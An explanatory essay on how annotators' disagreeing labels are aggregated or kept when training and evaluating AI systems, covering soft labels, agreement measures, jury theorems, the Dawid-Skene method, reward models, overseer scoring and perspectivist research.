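# Perspectivist annotation and single ground truth in training and overseeing AI

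## Labels, annotators and how many judgments become one

Data annotation means attaching judgments to raw material, such as a sentence, a photograph or a chatbot's reply, so that developers can use the results to train or test AI systems. Whoever makes these judgments is an annotator, and the judgment recorded for an item is a label. Some annotators are experts, many are crowdworkers, and some are AI models. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish three kinds of annotation task: labelling in the narrow sense (which species is this plant?), evaluation (which of these two replies is better?) and production (writing something new, such as a caption).

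People who judge the same item often disagree. Developers have mostly dealt with this by settling on one label per item and dropping the rest. This practice assumes a single ground truth, meaning that each item has exactly one correct label, its gold label. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) observed that most machine learning still relied on this assumption, although people disagree even on tasks that seem objective, such as marking parts of speech. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argued for data perspectivism, a practice that treats some disagreement as useful information.

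### Ten annotators and one reply

In a hypothetical case, someone asks an assistant whether it is safe to go running with a mild cold, and the assistant replies that they should see a doctor before doing any exercise. Ten annotators judge whether the reply is too cautious. Six say yes and four say no. The developer can store these judgments in any of the following ways.

| Record | What the dataset holds for this reply |
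|---|---|
| Named judgments | A1 yes, A2 yes, A3 no, A4 yes, A5 no, A6 yes, A7 no, A8 yes, A9 no, A10 yes |
| Soft label | yes 0.6, no 0.4 |
| Single label | yes |

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each option. A developer computes it by counting the named judgments, then gets the single label by taking the option with the larger share. Neither step can be reversed. A bare "yes" could have come from a 6–4 split or from a unanimous panel. The 60/40 figure records the split but not who dissented, so the developer can't use it to check whether A3, A5, A7 and A9 also said no to the next fifty replies. If they did, the four probably hold a different view of medical risk, but if a different four dissented each time, carelessness or hard cases would be a better guess.

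Some published datasets keep every annotator's label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a research competition on learning from disagreement, whose organisers released four datasets in a common format in 2025. The datasets include annotator IDs, each annotator's label, the soft label and the single label, called the "hard" label. In one item, a person walks into a room, Steve says "hi!", and the person answers "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of that answer 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, so the soft label puts half its weight on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3.

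Aggregation turns several labels for one item into a single label, most commonly by majority vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also describes weighted votes, which give more weight to annotators the developer estimates to be more reliable. A group of experts can also discuss an item until they agree on a label, which Basile and colleagues count as a way of using several perspectives. Researchers sometimes call the result of a vote a "silver label" and keep "gold" for labels that experts supply, as Harvey and colleagues explain, but teams often treat the silver label as if it were the truth.

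Combining several labelers' judgments can increase their agreement with researchers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early project on training models from human preferences, labelers chose the better of two summaries. On the part of the data where enough labelers had judged the same pair, a single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72 percent of the time, and the most common answer among three labelers matched it 77 percent of the time. The increase is consistent with part of the disagreement being random error that cancels out in a group, though the researchers' choices were also only human judgments.

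The majority also depends on who happened to be on the panel. Suppose that exactly 60 percent of all possible annotators would call the reply about running too cautious. A randomly chosen panel of ten would then return a "yes" majority about 63 percent of the time, a tie about 20 percent and a "no" majority about 17 percent. Most real panels are smaller than ten. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied a dataset in which physicians judged whether AI replies to health questions met written criteria. It holds 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5 percent of the cases. But 94.1 percent of the cases had exactly two physicians, so nearly all the splits were one against one and had no majority.

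### What developers do with the labels

Labelled datasets have two uses. The first is training, where the label is a target for the model's output. The developer feeds an item to the model, which outputs a probability for each possible label. A formula called a loss function expresses the gap between this output and the recorded label as a number, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce that number. The developer repeats this over thousands or millions of items.

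The same ten people's judgments can give a model different training targets, depending on which record of them the developer kept. Suppose a model is trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss, to answer "is this reply too cautious?" If the record is the single label "yes", the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to "yes". The loss is 0.51 at p = 0.6 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so training pushes the model towards near-certainty. If the record is the soft label, the loss is −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p). The lowest possible loss is then 0.67, at p = 0.6, and the loss at p = 0.99 is 1.85. If the developer kept named judgments, they could also train a model to predict what A3 in particular would say.

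To evaluate a model, the developer collects its answers on items that were not in its training data and compares them with the labels. With single labels, the usual score is accuracy, the share of answers that match. A model that answers "no" about the running reply is marked wrong, although four of the ten annotators gave the same answer. Leonardelli and colleagues scored soft labels and named judgments separately. For soft labels on yes-or-no items, they added up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for each option. A prediction of 0.9 yes and 0.1 no is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 away from a 60/40 split. For named judgments, they measured the share of individual annotators whose answers the system got wrong. A system that predicts "yes" for all ten annotators has an error rate of 0.4 on the running reply.

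### How much annotators agree, and why they do not

Teams usually check how consistent the annotators were before using a dataset. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same label, but it overstates their consistency because two people answering at random would also agree sometimes. If both say "yes" most of the time, they will agree often by chance.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. In the form that James (2026) gives in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures,

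κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance; negative values mean less than chance.

Suppose A1 and A3 judge whether each of 100 replies is too cautious. Both say "yes" to the same 60 and "no" to the same 10, so they agree on 70 and Pₒ = 0.70. A1 says "yes" 70 times in all and A3 says it 80 times. By chance they would both say "yes" to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the replies and both say "no" to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so Pₑ = 0.62. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.38, or about 0.21. If each annotator had said "yes" and "no" equally often, Pₑ would have been 0.50, and the same 70 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.40.

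Cohen's kappa works only for two annotators; a panel of ten would require a related measure, such as Fleiss' kappa. There is no agreed line between good and bad values. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale rates 0.21 as "fair", but James notes that researchers do not universally accept its thresholds. Values can also be low where an outsider would expect experts to agree. For example, Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides.

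What kappa leaves out is the reason for the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects, separate five sources of trouble, and every one of them could lie behind the four "no" answers about the running reply:

- Error: an annotator was tired and skimmed the reply.
- Ambiguity: the instructions never explained what "too cautious" means.
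- Impossibility: the exchange leaves out a fact that would settle the matter, such as whether the user has a heart condition.
- Subjectivity: some people want a health assistant to take fewer risks than others do.
- Identity: one "annotator" was a chatbot, in a study that wanted human opinions.

The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Retraining may make careless annotators more careful, but it can't supply a missing medical history. Harvey and colleagues report that annotation managers in an earlier study took low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more probably came from unclear instructions or insufficient data. High agreement can also mislead, since annotators may all misread a vague instruction in the same way.

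A bigger dataset does not necessarily reveal the reasons for disagreement either. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases the physicians would split on from features such as the criterion, the medical specialty and the wording. The best predictors each explained about 3 percent of the variation, and most of it remained unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate a settled difference of opinion from a judgment that a physician might have reversed a week later.

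### Reward models and overseers

Human judgments reach a chatbot less directly than in the training loop above. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model that predicts text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good replies for the model to imitate and to rank several outputs for the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, higher for replies that the contractors would be likely to prefer. (The Bradley-Terry formula is usually used to relate such scores to the probability of a preference.) The language model then wrote replies to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm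 adjusted the language model so that high-scoring replies became more likely. No human labelled anything in that last stage. If the comparisons led the reward model to give low scores to replies such as "see a doctor first", the chatbot will learn to avoid them with every user, including users who would have sided with the four. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences were mostly those of their labelers and researchers. The labelers may not agree very well with one another either. In the summarisation project of 2020, two labelers chose the same summary 72 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, for a kappa of about 0.44.

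An overseer is a person or a model, assisted or not, who judges an AI system's work, such as a physician who reads an assistant's health advice or a second model that checks the first one's code. The annotators in the running example are overseers in a small way. To find out whether a method of oversight works, researchers compare the overseer's verdicts with reference judgments from another source, called the answer key. Outside an experiment there is normally no key, which is why an overseer is needed, so researchers choose tasks for which they can obtain one. (In sandwiching, for instance, experts supply the key and non-experts try to match it with a model's help.) HealthBench, the dataset that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, includes a test of this kind in which the overseer is a model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded health replies, and the physicians' labels served as the key. The model scored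 0.709 on macro F1, a measure of classification quality on which 1 is perfect. Agreement between physicians ran from 55 to 75 percent, the same range as agreement between the model and the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the score probably reflects the physicians' disagreement more than any weakness of the grader. This would be hard to tell from the score alone, because when the key has one answer per case, an overseer who sides with a minority of physicians is marked wrong just like one who makes a plain mistake.

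Practical pressure favours the single label. Three of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some items in their data were truly ambiguous, but still needed one gold label for each because the next step in their project required it. Perspectivists disagree about how far to resist this pressure. The weak version of perspectivism gathers many judgments and still reduces them to one, while the strong version keeps them separate through training and evaluation. Uma and colleagues compared training methods across many datasets and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on how the resulting models were evaluated, so it is hard to judge a way of recording judgments without knowing its purpose. Should a developer keep the ten named judgments, the 60/40 split or the bare "yes" for each of these purposes: training a reward model, deciding how a chatbot should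 treat people who want different things from it, and marking an overseer right or wrong?

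## The case for one correct label

The case for giving the reply in the running example a single label rests on three premises: whether the reply is too cautious is a matter of fact, annotators report that fact with some error, and a group is more likely to be right than any one of its members because different annotators make different errors. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe roughly this as the longstanding practice in machine learning and then criticise it. If all three premises hold, A3, A5, A7 and A9 were probably mistaken about the reply, and a developer loses little by dropping their answers.

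The first premise can hold even when annotators disagree. Doctors can argue over a scan although the patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and programmers can argue over whether code contains a bug that running it would reveal. In cases like these, the single label is an estimate of something real, and the useful question is how to improve that estimate.

### The arithmetic of a majority

The claim that pooling cancels error has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, a result about how often a majority is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes a majority vote between two options by voters who are independent and competent (more likely to be right than wrong).

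Suppose five annotators each have a 70 percent chance of labelling a reply correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five annotators independently choose between two labels and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time. With 25 such annotators, it is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each annotator is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because a badly worded instruction misleads most of them, adding annotators makes the majority label less accurate. It is right 31.7 percent of the time with five annotators and about 15 percent with 25.

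Independence matters as much as competence. If all five annotators make exactly the same errors, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as one annotator working alone. If they answer identically on half the items and independently on the rest, the majority is right about 77 percent of the time.

Real annotators seem to fall somewhere in between. In the 2020 summarisation project, single labelers matched the researchers' choice 72 percent of the time. If labelers made independent errors and all pairs were equally difficult, three labelers together should have reached 81 percent, but they reached 77. Perhaps the labelers shared some errors, some pairs were harder than others, or the labelers as a group preferred different summaries from the researchers.

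In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that competence and independence are in tension. In annotation, for example, the shared training that makes people better at a task can also teach them the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

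Jury theorems assume that there is a correct answer, so they can't be used to show that there is one. Suppose people split 60/40 over the running reply only because they disagree about how much risk a health assistant should take. A panel of a thousand would return a "yes" majority almost every time, but that would only show which opinion is more common. The votes would look the same if each person instead had a 60 percent chance of being right about a factual question.

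### Estimating each annotator's errors

A plain majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. A developer who knew how often each annotator erred could weight their votes accordingly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate those error rates without already knowing the correct answers. Its data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023). The method has been a "workhorse for crowdsourcing" ever since, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

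Dawid and Skene give each annotator an error table, also called a confusion matrix. For every true class, the table gives the probability that the annotator will choose each available label. For example, an annotator asked whether replies are overcautious might correctly say "yes" to 90 percent of the overcautious ones but wrongly say "yes" to 20 percent of the others.

1. Guess the true label of every item. The majority label is a convenient start, and Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, began from the majority opinion in their own worked example.
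2. Treat these guesses as the truth. Count how often each annotator departed from them to fill in the error tables, and count how common each class is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each class for every item.
4. Put the new probabilities in place of the guesses and go back to step 2. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

The calculation in step 3 is

P(class k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

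where πₖ is how common class k is, yⱼ is the label that annotator j gave, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the probability that annotator j would give that label if k were the true class. Suppose two annotators who are right 90 percent of the time say "no" to a reply, and three who are right 60 percent of the time say "yes". If the two classes are equally common, "no" gets 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.0518 and "yes" gets 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.0022. The probability of "no" is 96 percent, although "yes" won the vote.

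The method assumes that each annotator's error rates stay constant and that annotators' errors are independent of one another given the true class, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. With only two annotators, it also needs outside information. Walter and Irwig show that two people answering yes or no leave five unknowns (two error rates each, plus how often the correct answer is yes) but only three independent counts to estimate them from, while three people leave seven unknowns and seven counts. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to merge labels from two language models, starting it from 400 human gold labels and building in an assumption that the models were usually right.

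Another, less conspicuous assumption is that every item belongs to one true class. A group of annotators may, however, consistently hold a different view from the rest. Suppose the ten annotators judge 100 replies carefully and none of them changes their mind. They all agree on 60 replies, calling 30 too cautious and 30 acceptable. The other 40 recommend a doctor for mild symptoms, and on every one of these the same six annotators say "yes, too cautious" while A3, A5, A7 and A9 say "no".

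Step 1 labels 70 replies too cautious. In step 2, the six are scored as perfect, and each of the other four is scored as missing 40 of the 70 overcautious replies, an error rate of 57 percent. Step 3 then confirms all 40 disputed labels with certainty, and the numbers stop changing. (Pullin and colleagues point out that this algorithm often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible.) The same 1,000 judgments could have come from four people who were always right and six who were too quick to say "yes", but the model fits the data better when the errors are attributed to four people than to six. It cannot represent the possibility that the two groups apply different standards.

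The low rating then reduces the weight of the four's votes on other replies. Suppose two of the six vote with them on a new reply, so that "no" wins by six votes to four. With an error rate of 5 percent for the six, to avoid zeros, and the other estimates unchanged, the formula in step 3 still returns "yes, too cautious", with a probability of about 99 percent. The two new "no" votes cancel two of the four remaining "yes" votes, and the original four's votes carry little weight because the model already gives them a high probability of voting "no".

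Walter and Irwig had warned that observers who often disagree with the majority may be using different criteria and need not be less accurate. In their example, three experienced readers looked for thickened lung linings in the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The second reader had an estimated false-positive rate of 3.5 percent, against about 1 percent for the others, and a false-negative rate of 36 percent, against about 24 percent. Walter and Irwig thought this reader might be less accurate or might be following a different diagnostic strategy. The first and third readers might also have shared errors, which would make the second reader look less skilled than he or she was.

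Pullin and colleagues apply the model to a similar case, in which five dentists judged from X-rays whether teeth were decayed. In 789 of 3,689 cases, only the fifth dentist saw decay. The model estimated that the first four were highly accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, and that the fifth was much more accurate on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. Someone could probably check whether the estimate for the fifth dentist was right by examining the teeth directly, but nobody could check the running reply this way without first deciding what "too cautious" means.

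### Correct by stipulation

A single label can also be defended as the result of a developer's decision. The developer writes a rule, and the correct label is whatever the rule implies. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation, in which the guidelines state one belief and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a platform's content policy needs prescriptive ones.

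Suppose the guidelines for the health assistant defined a reply as too cautious if it recommends a doctor for symptoms that the developer's medical advisers have listed as safe to manage at home, and the list included a mild cold. The correct label for the reply about running would then be "yes". The four dissenters might still think the reply sensible, but they would have misapplied the rule. If the list didn't cover exercise during a cold, their votes would be evidence of a gap in it. Röttger and colleagues argue that, under the prescriptive approach, every disagreement is a reason to retrain the annotators or repair the guidelines.

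They tested whether instructions could have this effect. They recruited 60 annotators in the UK through a crowdwork platform and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
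| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group shows that the high agreement came from the detailed guidelines and that the wording of the question made little difference. Its annotators had only a definition (abuse directed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one). They agreed no more than people giving their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about.

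The result is more impressive because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which the original three annotators had split two to one. For the same reason, the low figures in the other groups probably overstate the disagreement in an ordinary sample of posts. The experiment does not show whether the guidelines were good, since twenty people can apply a bad rule consistently.

Guidelines also leave gaps. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues accept that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. When the guidelines don't settle a case, annotators use their own judgment. The form of the question can also affect their answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a factual description and others judged whether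 it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that a rule had been broken than that the relevant features were present. So a developer who wants labels to follow a rule has to decide whether annotators should apply the rule themselves or only record the features it mentions.

### Standards written by experts

Someone also has to choose the rule. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems, gets its rules from experts. The method's first application is to how chatbots report the news.

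Senior practitioners look at the same AI outputs and explain their assessments in long interviews. A small internal group turns the transcripts into written standards. The standard for neutrality is a flowchart that begins with the type of request, so that a one-sided answer does not count as a fault when the user asked for the case for one side. Other experts, most of whom did not help write the standards, then use them to label a "golden set" of outputs. Finally, the team adjusts an automated judge, built on a language model, to reproduce these labels as closely as possible.

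When two experts disagree about an item, a senior expert decides the label, and if experts keep disagreeing, the team revises the standard. Goldfarb and colleagues separately handle cases of what they call "reasonable pluralism", where experts understand the task but still disagree at a deep level. A larger group tries to decide these items under the same guidelines, and takes a majority vote if it can't agree.

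To check the standards, the team had two experts label test items independently. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and aimed for at least 0.67.

| Standard | Alpha between two experts | Automated judge's F1 against the settled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
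| Response is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Agreement on political lean fell short of the target. The samples were also small. With about 160 test items for neutrality, the 95 percent confidence interval for alpha runs from 0.60 to 0.83. Even so, two people applied a written standard of political neutrality with notable consistency.

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two AI coding agents that had to devise their own measure of source quality without seeing any expert labels. The expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on detecting bad sources, while the agents reached 0.30 and 0.03. This is good evidence that the experts' standards contain something the agents did not work out for themselves. It is weaker evidence that the standards are right, because the experts' labels were the measure of success.

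Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets, and that a single label "collapses ambiguity that may itself be substantively meaningful". They plan to mark ambiguous cases in future versions. Their procedure ends with a majority vote because it requires a label, but that vote is also hard to defend with Condorcet's argument. By then the team has already concluded that the experts are not simply making mistakes, so there may be no error for the vote to cancel.

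### One truth and one decision

People often vote without assuming that the vote uncovers a fact. When a town council sets a speed limit of 30, the members who wanted 20 have lost, but they haven't made a factual mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly distinguish an epistemic view of democracy, on which voting is good because it tends to find the right answer, from a purely procedural one. Jury theorems belong to the epistemic view. In annotation, the claims "there is one truth" and "we need one decision" can both lead to the label "yes" for the running reply, but only the first implies that the four who said "no" were wrong.

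The practical arguments for single labels mostly concern decisions. One is that a system has to act. A platform either removes a post or leaves it up, and the assistant sends one reply about running with a cold. Fleisig and colleagues answer that a system can still produce a single output for everyone when people disagree, just as free societies agree on terms of cooperation without settling every moral question. The decision can also come after the data are stored. A developer might decide that the assistant should avoid any reply that more than half of annotators find too cautious, which rules out the running reply at 60 percent. If users later complain of reckless advice, the developer could raise the threshold to 70 percent, and the reply would be acceptable. This is weak perspectivism in practice, and it depends on keeping the individual labels, because a developer who kept only the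 "yes" would have to hire the annotators again to apply the new threshold.

Annotators who disagree also sometimes have compatible preferences. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of one annotator who prefers a non-discriminatory reply and another who prefers a concise one. Given two replies, they may vote differently, although a third reply could satisfy both.

Comparability is another reason developers give. If two laboratories test their models against the same gold labels, each gets an accuracy score and anyone can see which is higher. But this only requires that both use the same items and the same scoring rule. The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe ranked systems by their distance from soft labels, which also gives one number per system. Goldfarb and colleagues make results comparable over time by aiming to keep 65 percent of their test prompts unchanged from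 one round to the next, and they could do that whatever form the labels took. The argument has more force as a description of current habits. Fleisig and colleagues report that most perspectivist papers still evaluate their models against majority labels, partly because the field has few other ways to say how good a single output is. (A single answer key also affects how overseers score, which is a separate problem.)

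Accountability is the best practical argument for one correct label. If an assistant treats users badly, someone should be able to find the standard it was trained on and hold a person or company responsible for that standard. Röttger and colleagues call this a main advantage of written guidelines, since people can read the belief the labels encode and object to it. Goldfarb and colleagues add that the standard should come from someone other than the company under evaluation, which "cannot credibly grade" its own work. They publish their standards but not their test sets, so that developers can't tune their models to the test. Outsiders can therefore dispute the standards but can't easily check how the experts applied them to a particular item.

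This argument supports written rules, but it does not justify every use of a single label. When a developer asks ten people a vague question and stores the majority's answer, the developer has a gold label but no standard that anyone chose or can defend. Fleisig and colleagues object that boundaries drawn this way are hard to pinpoint and harder to contest, and they recommend that developers make such choices openly. A developer can also write a rule and still record the dissent. If the health assistant's developer publishes the rule about mild colds along with the 60/40 split, users can see who made the decision and how many annotators would have decided differently.

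## The case for keeping disagreement

Perspectivists accept that annotators make mistakes and that a vote can cancel some of them, but they reject the assumption that an annotator who disagrees with the majority is probably mistaken. Aroyo and Welty argued against this assumption in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), an article about seven "myths" of human annotation. According to Basile and colleagues, these myths include the ideas that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is always bad. Basile and colleagues developed the objection into a research programme in papers of 2021 and 2023. Plank, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), proposed dropping the word "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views can't all be right. She calls plausible differences "human label variation" and keeps "error" for differences with causes such as lapses of attention.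 In one of her examples, someone who is asked whether everything is OK answers "I'm just mad at my agent," which a careful reader could take as a yes or a no.

The argument for keeping disagreement has four premises:

1. Some disagreement remains among annotators who are careful and competent.
2. This disagreement has a pattern, in that certain people tend to side with one another.
3. Aggregation destroys the pattern.
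4. The lost information matters for the system's purpose.

The argument needs all four. For example, if careful annotators disagree but their disagreement makes no difference to the system, the developer may as well keep one label per item.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

Basile and colleagues call a project weakly perspectivist if its researchers collect several judgments per item but reduce them to one label, and strongly perspectivist if they keep all the judgments for training or evaluation. In either kind of project, researchers may collect extra labels because they distrust the annotators, or because they think people can classify the same thing differently without being wrong.

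Weak perspectivism therefore overlaps with the single-truth position. A majority vote among ten annotators on the example reply is weakly perspectivist. So is the Dawid–Skene method, even though it assumes that each item has one true class. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a study of how Americans judge political images, lists it among the typical weak methods. Anyone who believes in a single ground truth and wants to estimate it well has good reason to be a weak perspectivist.

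Weak methods can even remove more disagreement than an ordinary vote does. Basile and colleagues describe one that requires at least 12 annotators and discards an item unless the majority for its label is statistically significant. With 12 annotators answering yes or no, a conventional two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a majority of at least 10 to 2. With ten annotators, it requires at least 9 to 1, so the reply about running, which split 6 to 4, would be discarded.

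The border between weak and strong is not entirely clear. Basile and colleagues say that the easiest strong method is to copy each item once for every label it received, so that the running reply would appear six times with "yes" and four times with "no". But their table of methods lists copying as weak and training on soft labels as strong. With cross-entropy, the two are equivalent, because the ten copies have a total loss of −6 ln(p) − 4 ln(1 − p), exactly ten times the soft-label loss. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) uses "weak" differently, for work that collects and analyses separate labels but does not train or test models on them, so a weakly perspectivist project in this sense need not produce a single label for each item.

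### The intersubjectivity spectrum

Basile and colleagues place tasks on an "intersubjectivity spectrum" according to how much people's judgments coincide, from mostly objective tasks, on which annotators rarely disagree, to mostly subjective ones, on which they often do. No judgment is wholly subjective, because people share a language and a culture, and none is wholly objective, because even a sensor's reading depends on circumstances. They say researchers should work out roughly where their task lies before choosing between weak and strong perspectivism.

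Some medical tasks are less objective than an outsider might expect. Besides the kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, Basile and colleagues cite 0.29 for detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The 2023 version of their paper adds a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images, and Basile and colleagues conclude that the majority label represented the group poorly. But the same figure could arise if the majority was always right and every radiologist misread at least 11 percent of the images.

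The spectrum, like kappa, doesn't capture why annotators disagree, so opinions about a joke and readings of a difficult slide can fall at the same point on it. Basile and colleagues attribute low agreement partly to the skill and commitment that a task demands. For such cases they suggest giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, as someone who assumed a single truth would also do. A low kappa in medicine therefore doesn't show that careful and competent doctors would still disagree.

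### Disagreement among careful readers

Better evidence comes from textual inference, a task in which people read two sentences and judge whether the second is true if the first is. This task is a demanding test for perspectivism because it looks like a matter of logic and the answers rarely involve anyone's politics or identity.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They then removed 14 workers whose ratings were consistently out of line with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, so that a habit of pushing the slider to the ends wouldn't look like a difference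 of opinion.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reasoned that if disagreement is only noise around one true answer, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve centred on that answer. The curve might be wide for a difficult pair, but it should have only one peak. To test this, they set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks. They then checked which model gave the ten unseen ratings a higher probability.

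Suppose half the ratings of a pair cluster around −1 and half around +1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each cluster. The best-fitting single curve peaks at 0, where almost nobody put the slider. Its probability density at +1 is about 0.24, compared with about 0.66 for a curve with two peaks. The two-peaked model therefore predicts unseen ratings much better if they also fall near −1 and +1, but it has no such advantage if the two clusters were an accident of who happened to answer first.

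The extra peaks made no difference for most pairs, but where they did, the model with several peaks nearly always did better. Plank reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of their data. The disagreements persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the workers saw.

The researchers deliberately kept their instructions light to learn what people infer without detailed guidance. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, and they might have done so here. A second peak in the ratings also shows only that a split is reproducible. If half of all readers misread a sentence in the same way, its ratings would have two peaks as well.

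Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected more labels and checked the workers more strictly. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Workers first had to answer five easy questions correctly, and about 40 percent of those who tried the textual-inference test failed. After a training round, about one item in ten was a check question on which more than 95 percent of an earlier panel had agreed. The researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75 percent on these questions or got four in a row wrong.

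Two of the items show why the number of labels matters. In one, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the question is whether the person is "falling to safety". Of the five original labels, three were "definitely correct" and two were "neither correct nor incorrect". The 100 new labels split 50–50 between the same two options. In the other, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Three of the five original labels were again "definitely correct", but 93 of the 100 new ones were "neither".

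The headphones item was never very controversial, but the first panel happened to lean the wrong way. Such reversals were common in ChaosNLI, where the majority label changed for 25 percent of the items from one textual-inference dataset and 32 percent of those from another. But Nie and colleagues had picked items on which only three of the original five annotators agreed, and the changed labels make up only about 4 and 5 percent of the full datasets. In a third dataset, which they relabelled completely, 11 percent of the labels changed, but each original label there came from a single annotation. These reversals are a reason to collect more labels, which a believer in a single truth can also accept. The parachute item supports the perspectivists' premise more directly, because a hundred screened workers came no closer to agreement than five had.

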